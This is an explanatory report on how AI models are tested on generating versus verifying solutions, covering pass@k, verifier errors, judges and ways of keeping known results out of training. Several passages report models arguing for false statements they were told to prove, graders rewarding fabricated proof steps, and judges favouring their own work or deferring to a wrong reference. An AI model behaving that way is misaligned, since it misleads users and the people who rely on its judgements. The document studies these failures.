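# Recognising a solution versus finding it: how AI models are tested on known innovations

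## Why checking an answer can be easier than finding it

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write text of their own, including proofs, computer code and plans for experiments. A model can often confirm that a solution works when shown it, but still fail to find it when given only the problem. Researchers call the difference between these abilities the generation-verification gap.

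A model can fail to find an answer that it is able to check. Whether it counts as failing depends on how many attempts the tester allows. What it can check depends on whether it has only its own judgement or also a calculator, a set of software tests or a program that checks proofs line by line.

The difference matters for judging whether AI can automate research, because researchers have to find ideas that nobody has given them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that AI agents working without the answer achieved at most 15% of the improvement that human researchers had got from one recent training technique. Agents that can explain or implement such a technique on request might still score this low when they have to find it themselves.

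### Factoring 8051

In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), the mathematician Carl Pomerance recalls a school contest from around 1960 in which students had five minutes to factor 8051 without a calculator.

Suppose the task is to find two primes that multiply to 8051. If someone proposes 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer. The obvious way to find them is trial division, which means dividing 8051 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. The first prime that works is 83, the 23rd prime, so finding the factors this way takes 23 divisions, compared with one multiplication to check them.

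As numbers get larger, finding their factors takes far more work than checking them. If a 30-digit number is the product of two primes of similar size, finding them by trial division takes roughly 10^15 steps, while multiplying them to check the answer can still be done with pen and paper.

There is a wrinkle, though. 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and a difference of two squares factors at once into (90 − 7)(90 + 7). A student who thought of this would hardly have to search at all. Pomerance suspected that there was a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, went over to trial division too late and missed the problem. So the cost of finding the answer depends on the method that comes to mind, while the cost of checking it stays the same. (Nor is the trick a general remedy. As Pomerance points out, it is quick only when a number has a divisor close to its square root, and few numbers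 do.)

Much the same holds for longer chains of reasoning. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains in an appendix that generating a solution means finding a sequence of deductions that is coherent from start to finish, whereas verifying it means checking whether an existing sequence is valid.

### Four abilities and four combinations

In this report, generation means producing a solution from the problem statement alone. Verification means deciding whether a proposed solution is correct. Recognition means picking out the correct or better idea from among alternatives. Reproduction means turning a description of a known solution into a working version of it. For example, a student who reads about the difference-of-squares method and then writes a program to carry it out has reproduced the method, but this doesn't show whether anyone would have thought of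 the idea unprompted.

Recognising an answer is different from verifying it. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models definitions and asked for the matching words, then tested the same words in multiple-choice form. In one control, they replaced the right word with a wrong one that fit the definition fairly well. The models chose this decoy in 28% to 41% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the right word was included, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy, so plausible fit alone doesn't explain most of their success, though it may explain some. A model that could verify each option separately would have rejected all four in the control, but the multiple-choice format didn't allow that.

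Put "can or cannot generate" against "can or cannot verify" and there are four combinations. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found three of them by asking leading commercial models about dated facts:

- Old lottery numbers, which few people write about after the draw: the models could mostly neither supply the numbers nor check them.
- Recent stock-market closing prices, which get heavy coverage: the models could do both.
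- Basketball scores from around 2013: OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score only half the time, but it accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

As the basketball scores show, a model's ability to verify or produce an answer is a matter of degree, and it can change during training. When Davidson and colleagues trained smaller models on invented facts, the models consistently became able to verify a fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with more training.

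Davidson and colleagues separate those gaps in memory from computational gaps, such as the one in factoring, and from aesthetic gaps, where a model prefers better writing than it can produce. Computational gaps bear most directly on discovery, and one experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows such a gap clearly. The task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. A small model learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones, perfectly on the networks in its training set and almost perfectly on new ones, but it could not generate a valid route for any of them. The gap is smaller, but in the same direction, for stronger models on harder mathematics. The three models in *Hard2Verify* (2025) were more often right when judging the steps of their own solutions than when writing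 them.

The remaining, odd combination is a model that produces good answers but cannot judge them. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, the best-known statement of this reverse gap, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, with people on 13 language datasets. On each dataset, the models and people both wrote responses and chose the right response from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing. Performance at choosing depended heavily on the wrong options offered. On one summarisation task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were off topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

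This claim compares models with people, so it does not show that a model judges worse than it writes in absolute terms. GPT-4 is also several generations old, but the weakness has not simply disappeared with better models. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models, by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which the more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and were sometimes more biased. A model with this bias may well write the right answer on one attempt and then submit a different one.

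### How many attempts count as failing

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can fail a problem on Monday and solve it on Tuesday. It therefore makes sense to talk about the chance p that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) derives the standard measure from exactly this step. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

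pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a whole set of problems, the score is the average of this quantity over the problems.

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.001), its chance of solving it at least once (pass@k) is about 63% with 1,000 attempts and about 99.995% with 10,000. Two testers could therefore report that the same model cannot solve the problem or that it nearly always does, depending on how many attempts they allow.

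Somebody still has to pick out the one good attempt. Given a reliable checker, a model can keep trying until an attempt passes, and any p above zero, however small, eventually yields a solution. This takes about 1/p attempts on average, here 1,000, and as many checks. Factoring is ideal for this because checking an answer takes almost no computation. Some open research problems are suitable too. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* introduces HorizonMath, a collection of 113 mostly unsolved problems for which a computer can test a proposed answer with little computation, and reports new solutions from GPT 5.4 Pro to three of them.

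Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if a checker sometimes passes wrong answers, resampling cannot raise accuracy above a certain limit. For example, if p is still 0.001 and the checker passes every right answer along with 1% of the wrong ones, then about 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones will pass out of 100,000 attempts. Only about 9% of the answers that pass are right, and making more attempts doesn't change that proportion. In their experiments with programming problems, where the tests missed some faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

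A high pass@k can mislead even when the checker is perfect, because a model can reach the right answer by luck. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, looked at a set of probability problems whose answers could take only 30 values. An ordinary model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each, but random guessing would find the right value within 100 attempts about 97% of the time. Dragoi and colleagues propose instead counting the problems a model solves in at least a fixed share of its attempts, such as 20%. Lucky guesses are much less of a concern when the answer is a long proof or a new algorithm, but a reliable checker is also harder to find in those cases.

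A model that never succeeds in testing may still have a success rate p above zero. As a rule of thumb, after n failures and no successes, p could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 21 failed attempts, Xia and colleagues counted a word as one the model could not name, but they note that the true success rate could still be around 14%. After 1,000 failures the limit is 0.3%, which would still mean finding the solution about once in every 333 tries.

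### Four causes of a failure to find

A low score shows that a model did not find the answer within a given budget, but not why. There are at least four possible causes, and they call for different remedies.

A model may fail to find an answer because it lacks the knowledge. It can't produce last year's lottery numbers if they left no trace in its training, because it has nothing to derive them from. By contrast, a clever enough model could work out an algorithm from scratch, but this doesn't always happen. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), three models received further training meant to suppress their knowledge of 20 classic algorithms, and there were 9 that none of them recovered without hints.

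Alternatively, the model may have the knowledge but fail to retrieve it. Xia and colleagues asked the model Qwen2.5-72B for the word meaning a belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21, yet it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every ordering they tried. When they added that the word begins with u, it produced "unilateralism" 20 times out of 20. In 20 new attempts without the letter, it never did. Xia and colleagues admit that the case is unusually tidy. A first letter also rules out many other words, so it may help a model work out the word as well as remember it.

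Much stronger models also often fail to recall facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and first gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact. If the model could usually complete the passage, or answer a question placed at the end of it, they counted the fact as stored. Then they asked about the fact in other ways. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer straight away. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Extra attempts help less reliably. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites work by Gekhman and colleagues on answers that a model ranks above every alternative but does not generate, even with extensive sampling.

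A third possibility is that the model occasionally finds the right approach, but the tester stopped too early to see it. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) calls a problem easy if more than 60% of attempts succeed, and reachable if between 10% and 60% do. Below 10%, a problem is rare but recoverable if 256 attempts have a better than 40% chance of solving it, and out of reach otherwise. That last boundary falls at a success rate of about 0.2%, so the problem with p = 0.001 would count as out of reach, although 10,000 attempts would almost certainly solve it. Zhou acknowledges that the cut-offs are conveniences.

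Finally, the model may never try the approach that works. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a model trained on written-out procedures for solving puzzles. When given the beginning of such a procedure, the model continued it with 92% to 95% accuracy, so it had clearly learned it. But when it had to start by itself, always choosing the most likely next word, it began the procedure 0% of the time and opened in its old way instead. If the reported figure is read as a ratio of probabilities, the old opening was several million times as likely as the new one. So p was not exactly zero, but it was effectively zero for any budget a tester is likely to have.

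The formula for pass@k also assumes that attempts are independent, but those made during a search within a single answer may not be. When the same author made the model write out its search, 69% of the rounds repeated an identical attempt because the model kept no record of what it had tried. Ten thousand attempts of this kind may therefore include only a handful of distinct ones.

Training can make a model stop trying an approach that it already used rarely. Developers often improve a model by having it attempt a problem several times, checking the attempts automatically and reinforcing those that pass. If an approach succeeds once in 100 attempts and the model makes eight at a time, 92% of batches contain no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model's attempts less varied. Zhou found that after ordinary training of this kind, single attempts succeeded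 more often, but the model lost some solutions that the original could reach by repeated sampling.

A model may have no successes either because its search was too short or because it never tried the right approach, so the tester has to look at the attempts to tell which. If the right idea appears in some of them, but badly executed or cut off halfway, a larger search budget is worth trying. If it never appears, the better experiment is to tell the model the idea and see whether it can do the rest.

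## Testing whether the model can verify

Before telling a model the idea, a tester can check whether the model recognises a working solution when shown one. If it doesn't, a larger search budget may be wasted, because the model could find the right answer and reject it. If it does but still never finds a solution itself, the problem lies in the search.

### Right and wrong candidates

The tester collects several solutions to the same problem, half of them right and half wrong in ways that are hard to spot. The model sees them one at a time, with no hint of which are right, and decides whether each is correct. The tester then reports the share of wrong solutions that the model accepts (false acceptances) and the share of right ones that it rejects (false rejections).

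Accuracy alone can hide the fact that a model accepts every candidate. Such a model scores 90% when nine candidates in ten are correct, but 50% on a balanced set. For unbalanced sets, Davidson and colleagues take the model's accuracy and subtract the score it would get by always giving the more common verdict.

The two errors also affect a search differently. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that a verifier that rejects half of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one has the same effect as halving p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. More attempts make up for false rejections but not for false acceptances, which limit what resampling can achieve. False acceptances have little effect in a short search. At a false-acceptance rate of 1%, they lower the chance of success over five attempts by at most five percentage points.

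*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model answered every question 64 times. From each model's answers to a question, the researchers took eight, four right and four wrong where there were enough of both. The same 15 models then judged these answers without seeing an answer key.

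In a test on a past innovation, a model that never finds the solution has no right answers of its own to judge, so the right candidate has to come from people instead. But a published method usually looks different from a model's failed attempt, and the model may judge them by style. One remedy is to rewrite all the candidates in the same format and at about the same length.

How hard the test is depends largely on the wrong candidates, or decoys. As Davidson and colleagues point out, it is much easier to reject Banana than London as the capital of France. Zhou and colleagues took their decoys from the models' own errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a model write flawed proofs and criticise them over several rounds to make them more convincing.

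Another source is genuine human mistakes. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes REFUTE, a collection of 324 faulty programs. The team started with 647 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and dropped the easy ones and those that a computer could not readily grade. For each of the remaining 403, they looked for a wrong program that had passed all the organisers' tests or, failing that, many of them. They then had a model write a generator of random inputs without seeing the faulty program, ran it for up to a minute, and removed the 58 programs that failed on its inputs. They also removed 21 programs with deliberately planted bugs.

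The random-input step is worth copying because nobody has to understand a program to reject it when it fails on random inputs. But so much filtering leaves only unusually well-hidden mistakes, so the results don't apply to the average bug.

### Why showing the known solution is a weak test

If a tester asks, "Here is the known solution, does it work?", the model can answer yes without checking anything, because calling the solution known implies that it works.

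To test whether a model can verify solutions, the tester can present wrong ones under the same label as the right ones. Suppose the model accepts 95% of the right solutions that carry the label and 90% of the wrong ones. It is hardly telling the two apart, although the 95% alone would look like good verification. If the tester also shows each candidate without the label, the change in the model's verdicts shows the effect of the label alone.

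*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) measured a similar effect. Models judged whether AI agents had put the right values into software commands, using a reference text that gave the right value. The experimenters then replaced that value with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On two sets of test problems, all four judges accepted between 20 and 58 percentage points more of the wrong values, and between 15 and 57 points fewer of the right ones. The change even overturned verdicts that the judges had got right without any reference.

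Models that write proofs also tend to argue for whatever statement they are given. *BrokenMath* (2025) describes a test of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on false mathematical statements. The model tried to prove a false statement when told to, and in 97.7% of cases it tried to prove the opposite when told to do that instead. Its attempt to prove a statement was therefore not evidence that it had judged the statement true.

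Models that grade proofs can go wrong in the same way. *QEDBENCH* (2026) gives examples of exam questions that asked for a proof of something false. In one, nearly all the leading models used as graders gave 0.9 out of 1 to answers that invented algebraic facts to reach the false conclusion. In another, the answer correctly objected that part of the claim was false. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave it 0.9, while DeepSeek-V3 gave it 0.75, taking marks off for the refusal. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

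*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) turns the idea into a score. A model is asked to prove a false statement, made by altering a true one. It gets two points for explicitly saying that the statement is false, and one point if it neither says so nor fully accepts the statement. A tester could similarly change one essential step of a past innovation, present the result as the published method, and ask the model to explain or implement it. If the model explains the broken version as fluently as the real one, its explanation of the real one is poor evidence that it verified the method.

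### Running the solution, comparing answers and judging

The tester also has to know which candidates are right, and this knowledge must not come from the model under test.

The obvious way to check a program is to run it, but this reveals only the errors that the chosen inputs trigger. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes a system that writes inputs designed to break contest programs, and so catches wrong programs that had passed the older tests.

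A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its own formal language, but it can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. In one example from *FaithformBench* (2026), a model was given the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. It translated the claim into Lean with x declared as a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. Because anything follows from a contradiction, the translated claim was a valid theorem in Lean.

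Comparing the answer with an answer key takes even less work. *VerifyBench* (2025) includes a typical instruction for a model to compare only the final results and ignore errors in the working. This method accepts correct answers supported by bad arguments, so *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) adds a judge that reads the working and applies it to 3,528 solutions by eleven models.

When a solution can't be checked by running it or comparing it with an answer key, a person or a model has to judge it. In *LemmaBench* (2026), models tried to prove lemmas (small theorems) from recent research papers, and another model judged the proofs. Human experts agreed with 67% to 83% of its acceptances. Even a careful judge could get that result, because the models proved only 7% to 12% of the 240 lemmas. If 20 of 240 proofs were right, and a judge accepted all of those and just 3% of the wrong ones, it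 would accept about seven wrong proofs, and experts would confirm only about 75% of its acceptances. Harder problems yield fewer correct proofs, so the judge needs a lower false-acceptance rate for its acceptances to be reliable.

### The gap as a number

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generation-verification gap a formal definition. Write J(f) for the average quality of the answers that a model f produces. A verifier g, which may be the same model, scores each answer, and a rule w turns the scores into weights. The simplest rule keeps the answers that g accepts and drops the others. The gap is the average quality after this filtering minus the average quality before it:

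gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here û_g is the verifier's score and f[w(û_g)] stands for the reweighted answers.

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 20 times. It then judges its own answers, accepting 80% of the right ones (16) and 20% of the wrong ones (also 16). Half of the 32 accepted answers are right, up from 20% of the original 100, so the gap is 30 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides this by the largest possible improvement (80 points) to give 37.5%.

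In general, if a share p of the answers is right and the verifier accepts a share a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones, then

gap = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)) − p

If the model gets some answers right and some wrong, filtering raises its accuracy when the share of right answers it accepts (a) is larger than the share of wrong answers it accepts (b). Filtering makes no difference when the two are equal, and lowers accuracy when b is larger. If the same model accepted 60% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, filtering would lower its accuracy from 20% to about 14%.

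The formula also shows why the gap depends so much on whose answers the verifier is checking. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger one. If it accepts 95% of the right answers in both cases, and 20% of all answers are right, filtering raises the share of right answers among those accepted to about 43% for the weaker model, but only to about 22% for the stronger one. Zhou and colleagues found in individual cases that weak models tend to contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. Strong models may make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

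Problem difficulty had little consistent effect on how often judges rejected wrong answers, but they rejected right answers more often on hard problems. This may be because a judge often works out its own answer and compares it with the one given. Consistent with this, *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that telling judges to use their own answer as a reference made them better at catching errors when that answer was right, and worse overall when it was wrong. On the harder mathematics problems of Zhou and colleagues, even the most capable judges levelled off at about 65% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

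If the model never produces the solution, p is zero and so is the formal gap, even if the model would accept the solution every time and reject every decoy, because filtering can't select an answer that isn't among the attempts. The gap measures how much a model can gain by checking its own attempts. To learn whether the model would recognise a known innovation it cannot find, the tester still needs the balanced test, with a right answer supplied from outside.

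Song and colleagues measured the gap by collecting 128 answers to each question and one verdict on each answer. On 3,610 trivia questions, filtering changed the accuracy of the Qwen2 models by less than one percentage point, even though the largest of them got 41% right. At the other extreme, on 4-by-4 Sudoku, filtering raised the largest Qwen2 model's accuracy by 17 points, from 8.8%. For the three smaller models, the Sudoku gap was within 0.1 points of zero, and for two of them it was slightly negative. All of these models are now old, but the Sudoku result still shows that a language model can fail at a check that is very easy for a computer program, in this case looking for repeated numbers in a finished grid.

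### Picking the best of many attempts

Often a verifier gives scores, and the model submits the attempt with the highest one. Suppose that the true quality of the attempts and their scores both follow bell curves, in units of standard deviations from the average, with correlation ρ between them. The true quality G of an attempt with score P is then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is noise that has nothing to do with the scores. Picking the highest P tells us nothing about Z, so the noise in the chosen attempt averages out to zero. What remains is

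expected quality of the chosen attempt = ρ × expected highest score among N attempts

A perfect verifier has ρ = 1, so an imperfect one gets ρ times the perfect verifier's gain for any N above one. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves this for language models' answers, and *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026) derives the same law for models that generate video.

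With eight attempts, for example, a perfect verifier picks one that is on average 1.42 standard deviations better than a random attempt. A verifier with ρ = 0.5 gains 0.71 and would need roughly 270 attempts to reach 1.42.

The exact factor depends on the bell curves, and Reddy M and Karmakar show that it can fail badly without them. In one of their tests, a verifier with ρ of about 0.5 got only 32% of the perfect verifier's result at 4,096 attempts. In another, language models acting as judges got 74% at 32 attempts with a ρ of 0.12. Choosing the best of N only requires the top of the ranking to be right, whereas an ordinary correlation measures the fit across all the attempts. A version of the law based on ranks predicted the judges' results with a median error of about 4%.

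More attempts can do harm when the verifier is weak. In a small programming test by Reddy M and Karmakar, a verifier that ran the programs raised the average score from 0.08 with one attempt to 0.83 with 2,048. A second verifier looked only at surface features of the programs. The true quality of its choices peaked at around 512 attempts and then fell to 0.10, while the scores it gave them kept rising. That many candidates nearly always include a bad program that happens to look good.

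In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested how well a recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, selects from its own attempts. The model made eight attempts at each of 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number. At least one attempt was correct for 47 problems (54.7%), but the model chose a correct one for only 36 (41.9%).

Jain calls this shortfall a cliff, but also reports that self-selection recovered 36% of the available gain. If the gain is measured from a random choice among the eight attempts, random choice scored about 35%, and the model's own judgement added about seven points out of a possible 20. The gap, as Song and colleagues define it, is positive but much smaller than it would be with a perfect checker.

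The absolute shortfall was larger for the stronger of the two models that Jain tested. This agrees with the finding that strong models' errors are harder to catch, though two models can't establish a trend. A stronger verifier from another company improved selection by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one reduced it by 2.3. With 86 problems in the test, those changes amount to only three problems and two problems, so both are weak evidence. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) provides broader support for using an outside checker, reporting that verification helps less the more similar the solver and verifier are.

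### Refuting a wrong solution

REFUTE gives the model a problem and a faulty program, and the model has to supply an input on which the program gives the wrong output. A computer checks the input by running the faulty program and a correct one on it and comparing their outputs. A model that calls every program faulty without supplying such an input scores nothing.

Sinha and colleagues found that the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke fewer than 9% of the programs, although they estimate that it could solve about 48% of the same problems from scratch. They based this estimate on the model's contest rating and the problems' difficulty ratings, without having the model solve them, but the gap is far too large for estimation error to explain.

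Seeing a correct program hardly helped the models. The score of o3-mini rose from 8.6% to 9.3%, while that of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 5.8% to 4.6%. A correct program did help DeepSeek-V3 when the model used it to check randomly generated inputs. DeepSeek-V3 broke 4% of the faulty programs when it compared them with a simple program it had written itself, and 15% when it compared them with a correct one. Without the correct program, many searches stopped at an input that broke nothing, mostly because the model's own program was wrong.

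These models date from early 2025, so the 9% figure may not hold for current ones. *CodeHacker*, which includes a similar test, reports that advanced reasoning models are clearly better than others at breaking incorrect programs.

### Why the gap changes size and sign

One reason is that checking doesn't always save work. A Sudoku grid can be checked with a short procedure, but to show that a program is faulty, a model has to find an input that makes it fail among an enormous number of possible inputs. That search can be harder than writing a correct program. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* argues more generally that the classical argument that checking is easier than finding concerns computation, and is irrelevant to the extent that a language model is retrieving something similar from memory. That seems right for the small models on Sudoku, but not for the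 largest, whose accuracy nearly tripled when it filtered its own answers.

Two studies that tested models on facts measured different things, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Song and colleagues found almost no gap between producing and verifying answers on trivia, whereas Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to verify a fact before they can produce it. Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers, so a fact that a model never produced could not contribute to the gap, and the wrong answers were the ones that the model found most plausible. Davidson and colleagues supplied both the right answer and the wrong one.

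Giving a model candidate answers can make a large difference. GPT 5.4, for example, was much better at judging old basketball scores than at producing them. Davidson and colleagues imagine two people who disagree about the score of one of these games and ask the model about each score. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. So when it accepts only one score, it is right about 97% of the time.

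Calderon and colleagues found a similar difference with facts that models had stored. A model that has learned that Oasis played its first concert at a particular club may struggle to say which band played its first concert there. GPT-5 recalled the answer to 83% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse ones were no harder than the originals for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Strictly speaking, this tests recognition rather than verification, because the format guarantees that one option is right.

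A high acceptance rate for right answers can mislead if the test has no good decoys. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on an updated fact, the models stopped giving the old answer but continued to accept it alongside the new one. A test that offered only the new answer would not have revealed this. A model may likewise accept both a past innovation and the method it replaced, so the older method makes a good decoy.

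### Judging research proposals

Researchers must use judgement to choose what to try before there is anything to run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the benchmark, a model must say which of two proposals the researcher preferred.

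Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, on which a human expert's estimated accuracy was 77%.

The models scored between about 41% and 60%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, improving from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. With 92 pairs, chance alone can easily move a score by ten points in either direction, so only Fable 5 did better than guessing, and by a narrow margin.

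Part of the failure had little to do with research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the question was left out, their accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

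*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model could disagree with the experts and be right. An agent that reviews its own paper has to make the same sort of judgements, with even less to check them against. Baig and colleagues went through the experts' discussions and traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. An experiment might settle those disagreements, but more careful reading would not.

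## Keeping the answer out of the model

In a rediscovery test, a model has to find a known result that the tester withholds from it. If the model saw the result in training, it may answer correctly from memory, and the test no longer measures discovery.

One task in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* is to devise a fast way to find the shortest route from one point in a network to every other point. Dijkstra's algorithm, a textbook method from the 1950s, does this. The prompt tells the model to derive a brand-new approach instead of adapting an existing one. Even so, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, stated in its reasoning that Dijkstra's algorithm should work and wrote it out. It solved the task in all 128 attempts.

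Memory of the answer weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model could invent the algorithm, and that a model with this ability would pass the test 95% of the time. If a model without the ability would still pass 90% of the time from memory, a pass raises the tester's estimate from 50% to only about 51%. If memory gave no help, a model without the ability might pass 5% of the time, and a pass would raise the estimate to 95%. A failure lowers the estimate in both cases.

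Testers have at least five ways to keep the answer out of the model. Each can make the score too high if part of the answer leaks back in, or too low if it weakens the model or makes the task artificially hard.

| Remedy | Main cost | How the answer leaks back |
|---|---|---|
| Results newer than the training data | Few results qualify, and each new model rules some out | Wrong cut-off dates, earlier papers on the same subject |
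| Training only on old text | A new model from scratch, far weaker than current ones | Misdated documents, later footnotes, help from modern models |
| Unlearning | Extra training for every result, possible damage to the model | Knowledge that the model hides but can still use |
| Invented worlds with hidden rules | Distance from real science | Logs of earlier runs, rules that resemble familiar ones |
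| Unpublished results | Researchers' cooperation, and each result soon expires | Earlier papers, drafts and talks |

### Results newer than the training data

The easiest way to keep the answer out of the model is to choose a result that appeared after the model's training data ends. The tester does not have to alter the model, so this works with the strongest models available. But the tester has to trust the developer's cut-off date and keep the model off the web.

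Testers can also use memorisation probes, which are questions that a model should answer well only if it has seen the paper. These can mislead too. In one disputed test, the testers took four recent AI safety papers, hid everything but the main claim, and asked seven models to predict the remaining experiments. As a probe, they asked each model whether it recognised the masked paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that they recognised a paper from December 2025. A critic pointed out that Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and that Sonnet 4.6's training data ended in May 2025, so neither could have seen the paper.

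The testers then gave the models only the titles and asked for the authors' surnames. For the December paper, no model got any of the six names right. For another paper, three models got four of the five. They may have known those names from a well-known earlier paper by the same four people on the same subject, rather than from memorising this one, because every model missed the fifth author, who was new to the team. On two other papers, the only correct guesses were Li and Wang, which are very common surnames.

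So the models were probably guessing from older work, which didn't help them much. Between them, they predicted only two of that paper's seven hidden claims, the lowest share for any of the four papers.

The critic suggested a better probe, in which the tester gives the model the paper's title and authors and asks it to recall as many details of the paper as it can. The tester also asks a model that finished training before the paper existed the same question. That second model can only guess, so its score is a baseline for guessing, and only a clearly higher score from the first model is evidence that it remembers the paper.

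### Training only on old text

A more drastic remedy is to train a new model only on text from before the discovery. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a cut-off of 1911 to test whether a model could rediscover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in the journal *Nature*, describes this proposal and the first attempts at something similar.

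The Einstein Test is a more detailed version of the idea. Developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a breakthrough, so nobody can tailor the system to it. The system may learn only from knowledge that predates the discovery. It can ask for experimental data, which a team of experts supplies if the experiment was possible at the time. Otherwise, the system can suggest another experiment, and the team must have it carried out. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

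The testers also have to explain the problem without giving away which facts matter. In 1911, for example, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly from Newton's prediction, but this was one of many puzzles in physics. A tester who mentions the drift in the prompt tells the system which puzzle is important.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. According to Zhang, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed and imitated the language of old physics texts.

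Even that one success is hard to interpret. We notice the remark about pulses because we know what was discovered later, but a physicist in 1900 would have had to pick it out from all the model's other answers. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, in which a passenger cannot tell gravity from acceleration. This was an important step towards general relativity, so it would be too strong a hint under the rules of the Einstein Test.

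According to one of Hla's model cards, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of the underlying model was also trained on some data from after 1900. The card describes a stricter version with 3.29 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. They filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but modern facts still got in because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books have later introductions or footnotes. An early version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter model had also learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Zhang reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

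On average, the leaks seem limited. Levine and colleagues measured how well talkie predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It did worse on events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. But a rediscovery test depends on one particular result, and an average over thousands of events can't show whether the model saw that result in a stray footnote.

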